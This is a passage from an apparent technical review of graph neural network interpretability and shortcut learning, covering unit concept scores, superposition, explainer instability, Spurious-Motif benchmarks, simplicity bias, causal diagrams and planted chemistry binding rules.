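Here $C$ is the set of nodes that fit the description, $U$ is the set of nodes where the unit is on, and $a_i$ is the unit's activation at node $i$. For example, nitrobenzene is a carbon ring with one nitro group. The description "is oxygen or is next to oxygen" fits three of its atoms, the nitrogen and the two oxygens. Suppose a unit has activation 0.8 on each oxygen, 0.4 on the carbon that holds the nitro group, and 0 elsewhere. Two atoms are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the first fraction is 0.5. The total activation is 2.0, and 1.6 of it is on atoms that fit the description, so the second fraction is 0.8 and the score is 0.4.

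The final score is an average over all graphs. Xuanyuan and colleagues define a unit's interpretability as the score of its best description, and a network's interpretability as the mean over its units. A unit may score low because it responds to a mixture of unrelated patterns, or to a single clear pattern that is not on the list. A high score shows that people can predict when the unit is active, but not that the pattern determines the label. Many of the IMDb units that respond only to a node's number of neighbours had a perfect score of 1.

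### Longer training

In 2022, Xuanyuan and colleagues used this score to track networks during training. They trained networks of the same design for 1 to 400 epochs (passes through the training data) on MUTAG and on Reddit-Binary, a set of online threads that the network must sort into question-and-answer sessions and discussions. Interpretability generally fell as training went on. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 epochs with little loss of interpretability. After that, interpretability dropped sharply while accuracy hardly changed. On MUTAG, networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy but very different interpretability.

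This is better evidence of a divergence between accuracy and explanation quality than the FSAM cases, because the score is clearly defined and does not depend on the predicted classes. But the experiment is small. MUTAG has fewer than 200 molecules, so if a fifth of them are kept for testing, a single molecule changes accuracy by almost three points. Two networks with equal test accuracy may therefore not be equally accurate on a larger test set.

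Xuanyuan and colleagues suggested that there may be a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but their results fit this only partly. Late in training, their networks lost interpretability and gained almost no accuracy. Networks with ten layers had both lower accuracy and a less interpretable final layer than shallow networks, and the researchers suspected oversmoothing. Later work also suggests that a trade-off is avoidable. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (April 2026) describes a GNN with built-in concepts for nodes, subgraphs and whole graphs, and reports that this does not reduce task performance.

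The 2022 experiment does not show whether the less readable networks made their predictions for worse reasons. They may have memorised details of the training graphs, or they may have learned useful patterns that the list of concepts did not cover. Testing the 100-epoch and 400-epoch networks under distribution shift would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### Whether readable units matter more

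A fall in the interpretability of a network's units would be more worrying if the interpretable units were the ones that most affected its predictions. Xuanyuan and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset to examine this. They measured a unit's importance by how much its contribution differs between the classes, since a unit that supports every class equally does not help to choose one. The most important units on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary had middling interpretability scores of around 0.5, which in their experience was enough for a useful description. But importance did not fall as interpretability rose.

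A second measure, called correctness, is the absolute value of the correlation between a unit's activation and the network's loss (its training error) on each graph. Readable units scored higher on MUTAG and slightly higher on Reddit-Binary. This is weak evidence that readable units help, because the absolute value gives a unit that is most active when the network is wrong the same score as one that is most active when the network is right.

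Xuanyuan and colleagues found that switching a unit off and seeing what changes is a poor measure of its importance in a GNN, because many units are redundant. At least three units in their MUTAG network detected nitro groups. The same problem would affect the suppression experiment that a reviewer proposed for FSAM. If Raj and Mileo switched off one unit and the predictions stayed the same, the unit might still matter, because a near-duplicate could have taken its place.

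Mu and Andreas found a clearer relation in both of their networks, but with opposite signs. For each unit, they measured the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activated that unit. Accuracy was higher for more readable units in an image network that recognises scenes (correlation 0.31), but lower for more readable units in a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another (correlation −0.60).

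The lists of concepts explain the difference. The list for images contained objects, parts, colours and scenes marked by human annotators, many of which are good reasons for recognising a scene. The list for sentences contained single words, parts of speech and the share of words the two sentences have in common. These features are too simple for the task, so a unit that they describe well is probably a shortcut. For example, one unit made the answer "contradiction" more likely when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. Another did the same when the second sentence contained a verb such as "sitting" or "sleeping". A third was active when the sentences shared more than three quarters of their words, and made it more likely that the model would answer that the second follows from the first.

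These correlations compare units within one network, and some inputs are easier than others, so a unit that detects an easily recognised scene will look accurate even if the network barely uses it. Mu and Andreas therefore also inserted words and image patches chosen to activate particular units, and changed the networks' predictions in the ways they expected. This is stronger evidence that the networks relied on these features.

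### Mixed units and right reasons

The language network shows that readable units can encode shortcuts. The converse also holds, and a small example is enough to prove it. Keep the invented rule that a molecule is toxic if and only if it contains a nitro group, and consider a network with two hidden units that each respond to both nitro groups and chlorine:

| Nitro group | Chlorine | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
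|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The network predicts "toxic" when the sum is above 2. Chlorine raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount, so it never affects the prediction. The network therefore predicts correctly for the right reason, although neither unit is a nitro detector. An analyst who looked only at the first unit would find that it is on when the molecule contains a nitro group or chlorine, and might suspect a chlorine shortcut that the network does not use. A unit that detects only chlorine would have a perfect concept score, even though chlorine is the actual shortcut.

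Real networks contain many units that fit no single concept, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls polysemantic. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units of their image network and found that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it, a network can represent more features than it has units by storing them in overlapping combinations of units.

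In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) looked for such overlap. They built graphs from triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons, joined by random edges. One label applies if a graph contains both a triangle and a hexagon, and the other if it contains both a square and a pentagon. They trained 250 networks of each of three designs, with 16 hidden units per layer. For each kind of cycle, they then found the combination of units, or direction in activation space, that best indicated whether a node lay in it.

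In 88% of the GCNs that averaged their node vectors, at least two of the four directions nearly coincided (absolute cosine similarity above 0.9), even though sixteen units leave ample room to keep all four separate. The figure was 64% for graph attention networks (GATs), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and 44% for graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which have a more flexible update step. The directions for triangles and squares overlapped most often, as did those for pentagons and hexagons. Pertl and colleagues attribute this overlap to message passing, because detecting cycles of similar length requires much of the same information about short walks through the graph.

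Some of the networks classified the test set perfectly despite this overlap. The directions were much better separated after averaging over the whole graph, and nearly coincided in 45% of GCNs, 10% of GATs and 1% of GINs. Examining only the node vectors would have given a worse impression of the network than examining the graph vectors, which it uses to make its prediction.

In a second experiment, on chains of nodes with 16 possible node types, Pertl and colleagues varied the width of the last hidden layer. As the width increased, overlap fell, rose when the width was close to the number of types, and then fell again. The test loss levelled off at about the width where overlap peaked. Networks that perform about equally well can therefore have rather different internal geometry just because one is wider.

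Perfect accuracy on the cycle graphs does not prove that the networks detect cycles in general. Every node in a hexagon or in a pair of separate triangles has two neighbours. These GNNs start from each node's number of neighbours, so they would compute the same vector for all of these nodes. Only the random edges between cycles let the networks tell the hexagon from the triangles. A shifted test with the cycles joined differently might expose a shortcut that the overlap between directions would not have revealed.

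### Perfect accuracy and unstable explanations

Explanations of single predictions can also vary while accuracy stays constant. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GNNs to distinguish two kinds of 300-node random graph. An Erdős–Rényi graph links randomly chosen pairs of nodes. A Barabási–Albert graph grows one node at a time, and new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, which produces a few large hubs. In theory, the two kinds differ mainly in the distribution of node degree, the number of links a node has.

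Each node came with four input features:

- its degree
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other
- its core number, the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ links

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to four layers, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then ran GNNExplainer, a widely used method that estimates how much a prediction depends on each edge and feature. Degree was often no more important than neighbour degree or core number, and sometimes less. The ranking changed with the architecture, the number of layers and the size of the node vectors. It also changed, sometimes drastically, when they retrained the same architecture with a different random seed. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant,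 which agrees with theory because the coefficient is low in both kinds of graph.

They repeated the experiment on randomised versions of four real networks, including US airports and human protein interactions. Some versions kept only the numbers of nodes and links, others also kept every node's degree, and a third group also kept how often nodes of given degrees link to each other. The GNNs again classified every graph correctly, but the feature rankings were even less stable.

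Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that they cannot tell where the variation comes from. Training with a different seed may produce a network that uses different features, or GNNExplainer may produce a different explanation for nearly the same network. Running the explainer several times on one frozen network would help distinguish these possibilities.

Degree is also probably not the only right answer. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three links, almost every node has a core number of exactly 3, whereas core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A network that uses core number is therefore relying on a real consequence of how the graphs were generated. Since several features can each be enough to separate the classes, two networks with perfect accuracy may use different features without either being wrong. The study does show that a single GNNExplainer ranking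 is a poor guide to which features separate the two classes, or to which features another equally accurate network uses.

### Correct predictions without better explanations

Before their main experiments in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations are more accurate when the network predicts correctly. One might expect this because an explainer should recover the right pattern from a network that has learned it. They trained two-layer GCNs to classify nodes on seven synthetic datasets whose correct subgraphs are known, and explained the predictions with PGExplainer, which marks important edges. They measured explanation accuracy as the Jaccard coefficient between the marked edges and the edges of the correct subgraph.

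Li and colleagues found no notable difference in explanation accuracy between correctly and wrongly classified nodes. On all seven datasets, average explanation accuracy was lowest for the nodes the network classified most confidently. On one dataset, it was 0.55 for nodes with a confidence of at least 0.9 and 0.69 to 0.74 for the less confident groups. On the largest dataset, the gap was tiny, with an average of 0.401 for the most confident group and 0.405 to 0.428 for the others. Nodes with many neighbours also had less accurate explanations, which may account for part of the pattern.

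A correct, confident prediction therefore does not guarantee that the explanation marks the right edges. When the explanation marks the wrong edges, the network may still have used the right ones, since PGExplainer may have misidentified what the network relied on.

### Ten separate scores

Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, propose a framework called AIM that measures such properties individually. The A stands for the accuracy of explanations, and they report the accuracy of predictions separately. Two scores compare explanations of single predictions and of the whole model with known correct patterns. Five more assess explanations of single predictions, including whether they stay the same when the graph changes slightly or the explainer runs again. The last three assess the concepts a model has learned, including how much they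 duplicate one another.

The framework makes it possible to compare predictive accuracy with explanation accuracy across different networks. BA-2motifs is a synthetic dataset in which one of two small motifs determines the label:

| Network | BA-2motifs: correct predictions | BA-2motifs: explanation accuracy | MUTAG: correct predictions | MUTAG: explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 99.6% | 0.51 | 81.5% | 0.78 |
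| GAT | 92.4% | 0.26 | 80.0% | 0.73 |
| ProtGNN | 100.0% | 0.33 | 89.4% | 0.65 |
| GKNN | 99.2% | 0.49 | 75.7% | 0.80 |
| KerGNN | 99.4% | 0.33 | 81.9% | 0.76 |
| XGKN | 100.0% | 0.50 | 84.2% | 0.80 |

ProtGNN compares each graph with learned prototypes. GKNN, KerGNN and XGKN compare the neighbourhood of each node with small learned graphs called filters. On BA-2motifs, five of the six networks predict at least 99% of labels correctly, but their explanation accuracy ranges from 0.33 to 0.51. On MUTAG, ProtGNN has the most accurate predictions and the least accurate explanations. GKNN has the least accurate predictions but ties for the most accurate explanations. The MUTAG accuracies vary by six to ten points between runs, so the exact order is uncertain.

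Proszewska and Siddharth chose the explainer separately for each network, and the choice greatly affects explanation accuracy, so the differences above don't show that the networks' reasons differ. For the same GIN design on BA-2motifs, explanation accuracy was 0.25 with GNNExplainer and 0.50 with Integrated Gradients. For XGKN it ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. They also set the cut-off for which nodes count as important to the value that best matched the known answer, which makes all these scores somewhat optimistic.

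XGKN, from the same paper, is a redesign of KerGNN guided by the AIM scores. On BA-2motifs, it raised explanation accuracy from 0.33 to 0.50 with no loss of predictive accuracy. It is less clear whether XGKN also has better reasons for its predictions, because a network would also score higher if its reasons were only easier to extract.

In one of the AIM tests, Proszewska and Siddharth randomly altered the nodes or edges of the model's learned prototypes and filters and checked whether the explanations of single predictions changed. In the networks they tested before designing XGKN, the explanations often changed little. They suspect that these networks use their learned concepts less than the networks' designers intended, even though people can read each concept as a small graph.

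## How a graph neural network comes to rely on a shortcut

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its loss, which depends only on its predictions and the correct labels. If two rules give the same predictions on every training graph, they have the same loss, even if one uses the causal subgraph and the other a shortcut. The network can also learn a shortcut that fits the labels slightly worse than the causal subgraph does, if the shortcut is much easier to learn.

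### Three motifs and three bases

Wu and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark called Spurious-Motif to study this. It has 18,000 graphs, and each consists of a small motif attached to a larger base graph. The motif is a cycle, a house or a crane, and it alone determines the label. The base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. Each base has a matching motif: trees match cycles, ladders match houses and wheels match cranes. In the training data all three motifs are equally common, and a number $b$ controls how often the base matches:

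$$P(\text{base} = s \mid \text{motif} = c) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } s \text{ matches } c \\ (1-b)/2 & \text{for each of the other two bases} \end{cases}$$

With $b = 0.9$, about 900 of every 1,000 houses sit on ladders, 50 on trees and 50 on wheels. A classifier that ignores the motif and predicts "house" whenever it finds a ladder is right on 900 of them. The same holds for the other two classes, so its accuracy equals $b$. If the bases are assigned at random, as in the benchmark's test set, only a third of ladders are attached to a house, and the classifier does no better than guessing. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) notes that base and label are uncorrelated when $b = 1/3$.

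| $b$ | Motif classifier, test data with the same $b$ | Base classifier, test data with the same $b$ | Base classifier, random bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Raising $b$ from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the base classifier's accuracy by 30 points, although it still uses no information about motifs. At $b = 1$, no ordinary test can distinguish the two classifiers.

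Wu and colleagues trained ordinary GNNs on such data and tested them on random bases. Accuracy was 43.0% after training on balanced data, 39.7% at $b = 0.5$, 38.9% at 0.7 and 33.6% at 0.9, which is chance level. The correlation is only part of the difficulty. The test set also contains larger bases than the training set, and the networks did poorly on these even after training on balanced data, where the base does not predict the label. The benchmark is still hard. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 42% to 44% at $b = 0.9$ for self-explaining networks built on a GIN.

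### Why the worse predictor can win

When $b$ is below 1, the motif predicts the label better than the base does, but only for a network that can already recognise motifs. Suppose a network partway through training identifies the base almost every time but the motif in only 70% of graphs. At $b = 0.9$, relying on the base then gives fewer errors than relying on the motif. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias.

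Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the shortcut to come first. They consider two classes and write $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ for the strength of the causal feature and the shortcut, meaning how strongly the network's output responds to training on each. The shortcut agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of the training examples. At the start of training, the two features' contributions to the output grow at the rates

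$$R_c = \frac{\beta_c}{2}, \qquad R_s = \frac{\beta_s(2\alpha - 1)}{2}$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ appears because a share $\alpha$ of the examples pushes the shortcut's weight one way and the remaining $1 - \alpha$ push it back, whereas every example pushes the causal feature's weight in the same direction. The network therefore learns the shortcut faster than the causal feature if $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$. This requires the shortcut to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the causal feature when $\alpha = 0.9$, and more than five times as strong when $\alpha = 0.6$.

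If $\beta_s = 2$, $\beta_c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the rates are 0.8 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the causal feature. On the 90% of examples where the two agree, the network moves towards the correct answer at a rate of 1.3. On the other 10%, it moves away from the correct answer at a rate of 0.3, so its predictions there get worse at first.

The derivation assumes an extremely wide network with separate weights for the two features, and it covers only the beginning of training. What happens later depends on the loss. With the logistic loss that Fazla and Hashemi use, an example's influence on the weights shrinks as the network becomes confident and correct on it, from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 at an output of 3 in the right direction. Once the network has fitted most of the data with the shortcut, those examples contribute little more to training. The examples that the shortcut gets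 wrong still have a large influence, and the network could learn the causal feature from them. But a large network can also memorise them one by one, so even zero training error does not prove that it has learned the causal feature.

Experiments outside graphs support the general picture. Fazla and Hashemi trained an image network on Waterbirds, bird photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, and found that the background's contribution to the output settled much sooner than the bird's. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with a causal feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times larger in the input.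 Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. Linear models had little of it, but one hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it.

Availability and predictivity are related. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's availability rose with its correlation to the label, so a higher $b$ may make the base easier to learn as well as more accurate. It also describes a second shortcut in Waterbirds that the network learned more slowly than the true label, so shortcuts are not always learned first.

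### The same effect in graph networks

The clearest evidence for GNNs comes from Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits and turned each picture into a graph of at most 75 nodes. Each node represents a patch of the picture, and its features are the patch's position and average colour. The digit determines the label. At a bias of 0.9, for example, 90% of the zeros have a red background and the rest have a background of random colour.

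On test graphs with the same bias, accuracy was close to the bias itself, so it rose as the bias rose. On test graphs whose colours were unrelated to the digit, it fell:

| Network | Bias 0.8 | Bias 0.9 | Bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50.4% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| GIN | 57.8% | 36.8% | 16.0% |
| GCNII | 69.7% | 57.7% | 41.0% |

At a bias of 0.95, the GCN's accuracy was barely above the 10% expected from guessing, although the digit still determined every label in its training data.

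Fan and colleagues explain the result by the simpler structure of the background, but their other datasets fit this explanation less well. With pictures of clothing, which they consider more complicated than digits, the GCN's accuracy on random colours fell only from 63.6% to 47.7%. If the complexity of the causal part were decisive, the fall should have been steeper. "Simple" is also hard to define before seeing what a given network learns, and GCNII's much better results show that the network's design matters too.

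### What is easy to compute on a graph

A message-passing network can compute some patterns very easily. To find the dominant colour in the digit graphs, it only has to average the node features, without passing any messages. If every node starts with the number 1, summing over all nodes gives the number of nodes in the graph, and one layer that sums over neighbours gives each node's degree. Recognising a digit is harder because it depends on the relative positions of many nodes.

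The bases in Spurious-Motif are easy for the same reason. A tree has many nodes with a single link, a wheel has a hub linked to its whole rim, and most nodes in a long ladder have three links, so one layer of degree counting can distinguish these bases. The house motif has only five nodes, with two or three links each, and these degrees are also common in a ladder. The base also has more nodes than the motif, so it dominates any average over the graph. Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in an image network, which relied too heavily on the larger of two coloured shapes. For Spurious-Motif, the effect is an inference from how the layers work, since final accuracies do not show which part a network learned first.

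Several shortcuts can occur together. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a task in which a graph contains either a house or a cycle. In training, most houses came with a hexagon and mostly green nodes, while graphs with a cycle were mostly blue. The stronger these correlations were, the worse ordinary GNNs did when the correlations changed. When graph size also shifted, results varied more from run to run, even when the correlations were weak. Such combinations complicate testing, because a developer who randomises only the colours leaves the hexagon available as a shortcut.

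### Recurring neighbourhoods

In many graphs, linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, as when papers cite others in their own field. In a heterophilic graph, linked nodes tend to differ in class. In telephone fraud, for example, scammers mostly call legitimate users. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* that recurring neighbourhood patterns mislead GNNs on such graphs.

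One experiment used four synthetic graphs containing many copies of a cycle, grid or house, and relabelled nodes so that neighbours more often belonged to different classes. On one graph, the share of links between different classes rose from 26% to 85%, and the accuracy of a GAT fell from 84% to 46%. When PGExplainer was used to explain a GCN's prediction for a node in a cycle, it marked the cycle both before and after relabelling. The GCN classified the node correctly before relabelling, but afterwards it wrongly gave the node the class of most other nodes in the cycle.

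In their theory, a pattern can outweigh better evidence because a node's useful signal depends on a weighted average of how well its neighbours inside and outside the pattern match its class. If neighbours in the pattern get 80% of the weight and have a match of 0.1, while the other neighbours get 20% and have a match of 0.6, the average is only 0.2. A low average weakens the class signal, and this can repeat at every layer.

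The experiment is weaker evidence for shortcuts than the paper's title suggests. All nodes in a subgraph have identical features, so the networks have to rely on structure. Relabelling makes structure less informative about the label, which would lower accuracy whatever structural pattern a network used. Wang and colleagues also report that the training loss rose at first on the heterophilic graphs. A shortcut predicts the training labels, so learning one should lower the loss. Their finding is better described as a pattern that causes errors than as one that produces correct predictions for the wrong reason.

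### Edges that the label does not depend on

Sometimes the right rule ignores the edges. A molecule's weight, for example, depends on its atoms and not on how they are bonded. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, tested whether GNNs learn to ignore edges in such cases. They used a type of network with separate weights for a node's own vector and for its neighbours' vectors:

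$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N_i} h_j\Big)$$

Setting $W_2$ to zero makes the network ignore the edges. A GCN lacks this option because it applies the same weights to a node's own features and those of its neighbours. In a synthetic task, the label depended only on the sum of the node features, and the edges were random. The network reached 94.5% accuracy with the edges and 97.5% without them.

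The reason is how training chooses among rules that all fit the data. For a simple one-layer version of the network, gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that classify every training example with a fixed margin. Suppose that every node has ten neighbours and one feature, and that the network gives weight $w_1$ to a node's own feature and $w_2$ to each neighbour's. Summed over the graph, each node's feature then counts with weight $w_1 + 10w_2$. If this total has to equal 1, a network that ignores the edges needs $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, with a sum of squares of 1. The sum of squares is smallest, at about 0.01, when $w_1 = 1/101$ and $w_2 = 10/101$. The tendency towards small weights therefore favours using the edges, although they contain no information about the label.

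This does no harm as long as all nodes have the same degree, because the network still weights them equally. When degrees vary, the network gives too much weight to nodes with many neighbours. A network trained on graphs where every node has five neighbours learns $w_2 = 5w_1$. In a star of 20 nodes, the hub then has a weight of $1 + 5 \times 19 = 96$ and every other node a weight of 6, so the hub counts 16 times as much. In the experiments, networks trained on five-neighbour graphs scored 100% on graphs with other uniform degrees and 75.9% on stars. For some pairs of training and test graphs, the error rate is provably at least 25% even with unlimited training data.

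Relying on random edges has a similar outcome to relying on a shortcut, because the prediction depends on something irrelevant and fails when that changes. Random edges are not a shortcut in the strict sense, though, because they do not predict the label. On two real datasets, one standard GNN that used edges was less accurate than a model without them, scoring 73.1% against 74.1% on Proteins and 58.2% against 64.2% on Enzymes. Edges were useful on other datasets, such as the chemical dataset NCI1, where they raised accuracy from 72.8% to 76.5%. Adding artificial edges to make degrees more uniform improved every GNN on all 11 datasets. On Proteins, it raised the same GNN's accuracy to 75.5%, above that of the model without edges, which suggests that the original edges contained information that the network had used badly.

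In *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025), Bechler-Speicher and colleagues replaced the real edges in several benchmarks with a fixed regular pattern unrelated to the data. In five of nine experiments, GNNs did at least as well with this pattern as with the real graph, and on one molecular dataset a GNN did best with no edges at all. High accuracy on such a benchmark is not evidence that a network has found meaningful structure.

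### The causal diagram and what it assumes

Researchers often summarise the relation between the causal subgraph $C$, the spurious subgraph $S$, the label $Y$ and the whole input graph $G$ in a diagram like that of Wu and colleagues:

```
   Y
   ^
   |
   C - - - - S
    \       /
     v     v
        G
```

An arrow means "causes", and the dashed line marks a possible correlation whose origin the diagram does not specify. In Spurious-Motif, $C$ influences $S$ because the motif determines the probability of each base. There is no arrow from $S$ to $Y$, so changing the base does not change the label. A GNN receives only $G$, which combines the two parts, and the training loss does not indicate which part causes $Y$.

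Chen and colleagues (2022) add the environment, such as the laboratory that collected the data, and distinguish two cases. The spurious part $S$ may depend on $C$ and the environment, or on the label $Y$ and the environment. In the second case, if $C$ determines $Y$ only up to some noise, $S$ can contain information about $Y$ that $C$ lacks.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two training environments. The causal part of the graph agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, while the spurious part agrees 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. If the environments are mixed equally, the spurious part is right 85% of the time. The two parts' errors are independent, so the most accurate classifier follows the spurious part whenever they disagree. Training to minimise error therefore leads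 to the shortcut even without a simplicity bias.

The 2023 paper also proves that training data alone cannot always reveal which part is causal. For example, suppose the causal part agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part agrees 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the environments are mixed equally, both parts agree with the label 80% of the time. A second dataset with the roles reversed would look exactly the same, so any learning method must fail on one of the two. Knowing which environment each graph came from would reveal the causal part here, because only the spurious part's reliability varies. Without that knowledge, a method needs further assumptions, such as that one of the parts always has the stronger link to the label.

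The diagram also treats each subgraph as a single variable, although it consists of many nodes and edges. Suppose one atom in $C$ influences which atom appears in $S$, while another atom in $S$ influences a different atom in $C$. Merging each subgraph's atoms into one variable produces arrows in both directions between $C$ and $S$, a loop that a standard causal diagram cannot contain. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference in Graph Representation*, prove that merging can make a valid causal model impossible. They call this inevitable in their introduction, but in their proposition they claim it only "in certain cases".

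They also give conditions under which merging is safe. Nodes and edges that directly cause the label must stay separate from all others, and a merged cause of the label must not contain both a cause and an effect of some other variable. Checking this requires some knowledge of the causal relations the diagram is meant to reveal. When Gao and colleagues assigned some spurious elements to the causal part, accuracy fell, and results changed less on Spurious-Motif than on their more realistic molecule-like and citation-like graphs. Spurious-Motif fits the diagram almost perfectly because its designers chose each base as a unit, but few real molecules can be divided so cleanly.

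## Documented cases in chemistry, link prediction and software security

For most real molecules, nobody knows which part determines the label, so nobody can check directly whether a network has found it. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by giving real molecules invented labels. Their graph networks were almost perfect on held-out molecules but still depended on atoms that had nothing to do with the label. The other cases below use real labels, and the evidence that the networks relied on the wrong features is less direct.

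### Planted binding rules

McCloskey and colleagues took molecules from ZINC, a database of chemical compounds, and wrote 16 rules that decide whether a molecule "binds" to an imaginary protein. One rule, for example, requires a fluoride and a carbonyl group. The rules draw on ten kinds of chemical group and combine up to four of them with "and", "or" and "not". If two groups in a rule usually occurred together, a network could classify most molecules correctly by detecting only one of them. To prevent this, they gave each rule a dataset with 1,200 molecules for every combination of its groups being present or absent, so a rule with two groups had 4,800 molecules. They used about a tenth of the molecules for testing. For each rule, they trained two graph networks, a graph convolution model (GC) and a message passing neural network (MPNN).

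They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random binder a higher score than a random non-binder. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also computed an "attribution AUC" within each molecule. An explanation method called Integrated Gradients gives every atom a score for its contribution to the prediction, and the attribution AUC is the probability that an atom in one of the rule's groups scores higher than an atom outside them. For groups that must be absent, they reversed the sign of the scores. Six of the 16 rules show the pattern:

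| Rule | GC: model AUC | GC: attribution AUC | MPNN: model AUC | MPNN: attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| (phenyl and no carbonyl) or (alkyne and no ether) | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| unbranched alkane, primary amine and carbonyl, no ether | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

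A network that follows the rule can still have a low attribution AUC. Integrated Gradients may credit the wrong atoms, or the network may identify a carbonyl group by its oxygen atom alone. McCloskey and colleagues therefore edited molecules around the atoms with misplaced scores, making sure that the molecules still satisfied the rule. The network gave one molecule with the required amine, ether and phenyl ring a binding probability of 0.97. After they changed some ring atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away, the probability fell to 0.20. In a molecule from another dataset, they altered a carbonyl group that is not part of the rule, and the probability fell from 0.97 to 0.018. They found at least one such edit for every rule whose attribution AUC was not high.

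They then took a drug-discovery dataset for the protein ADRB2 and replaced its labels with ones generated by a plausible rule that requires a benzene ring and a charged amine on a two-carbon chain. A graph convolution model reached an AUC of 1.0 on held-out molecules, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, so atoms outside the rule usually scored higher than atoms in it. Only the amine consistently received high attribution scores. When a small edit made one molecule break the rule, the predicted probability of binding fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

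These edits prove that the networks had not learned the rules, but they do not measure how often the networks would fail, because McCloskey and colleagues chose the edits by hand. They recommended simpler models or more varied data but did not report whether either helps. Networks trained on measured binding might also learn something different from networks trained on invented rules. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) describes similar results for simpler, non-graph models that take a list of molecular fragments as input, including logistic regression and random forests.

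### Whether affinity predictors remember ligands

Drug designers want to predict affinity, which is how strongly a small molecule (the ligand) binds to a protein. They usually express it as a pK value, where each additional unit means binding ten times as strong. In *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023) asked whether graph networks learn how the ligand and protein interact or just remember ligands from training.

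They trained six graph networks on graphs with three kinds of edge: within the ligand, within the protein, and between the two. They then ranked the edges with EdgeSHAPer, which estimates how much each edge raises or lowers a prediction, and counted the kinds among the top 25. A network that had learned about binding should give a prominent place to the edges between ligand and protein, called interaction edges. As a check, Mastropietro and colleagues repeated the count with GNNExplainer. The arrows below run from weakly to strongly binding complexes, and RMSE is the root-mean-square error of the predictions:

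| Network | Ligand edges (EdgeSHAPer, average) | Interaction edges (EdgeSHAPer) | Interaction edges (GNNExplainer) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70% | 20% → 22% | 25% → 53% | 1.28 |
| GAT | 66% | 17% → 24% | 26% → 31% | 1.23 |
| GIN | 60% | 17% → 30% | 24% → 22% | 1.37 |
| GINE | 62% | 28% → 27% | 19% → 29% | 1.40 |
| GraphSAGE | 69% | 20% → 20% | 22% → 35% | 1.23 |
| GC-GNN | 45% | 34% → 52% | 41% → 58% | 1.35 |

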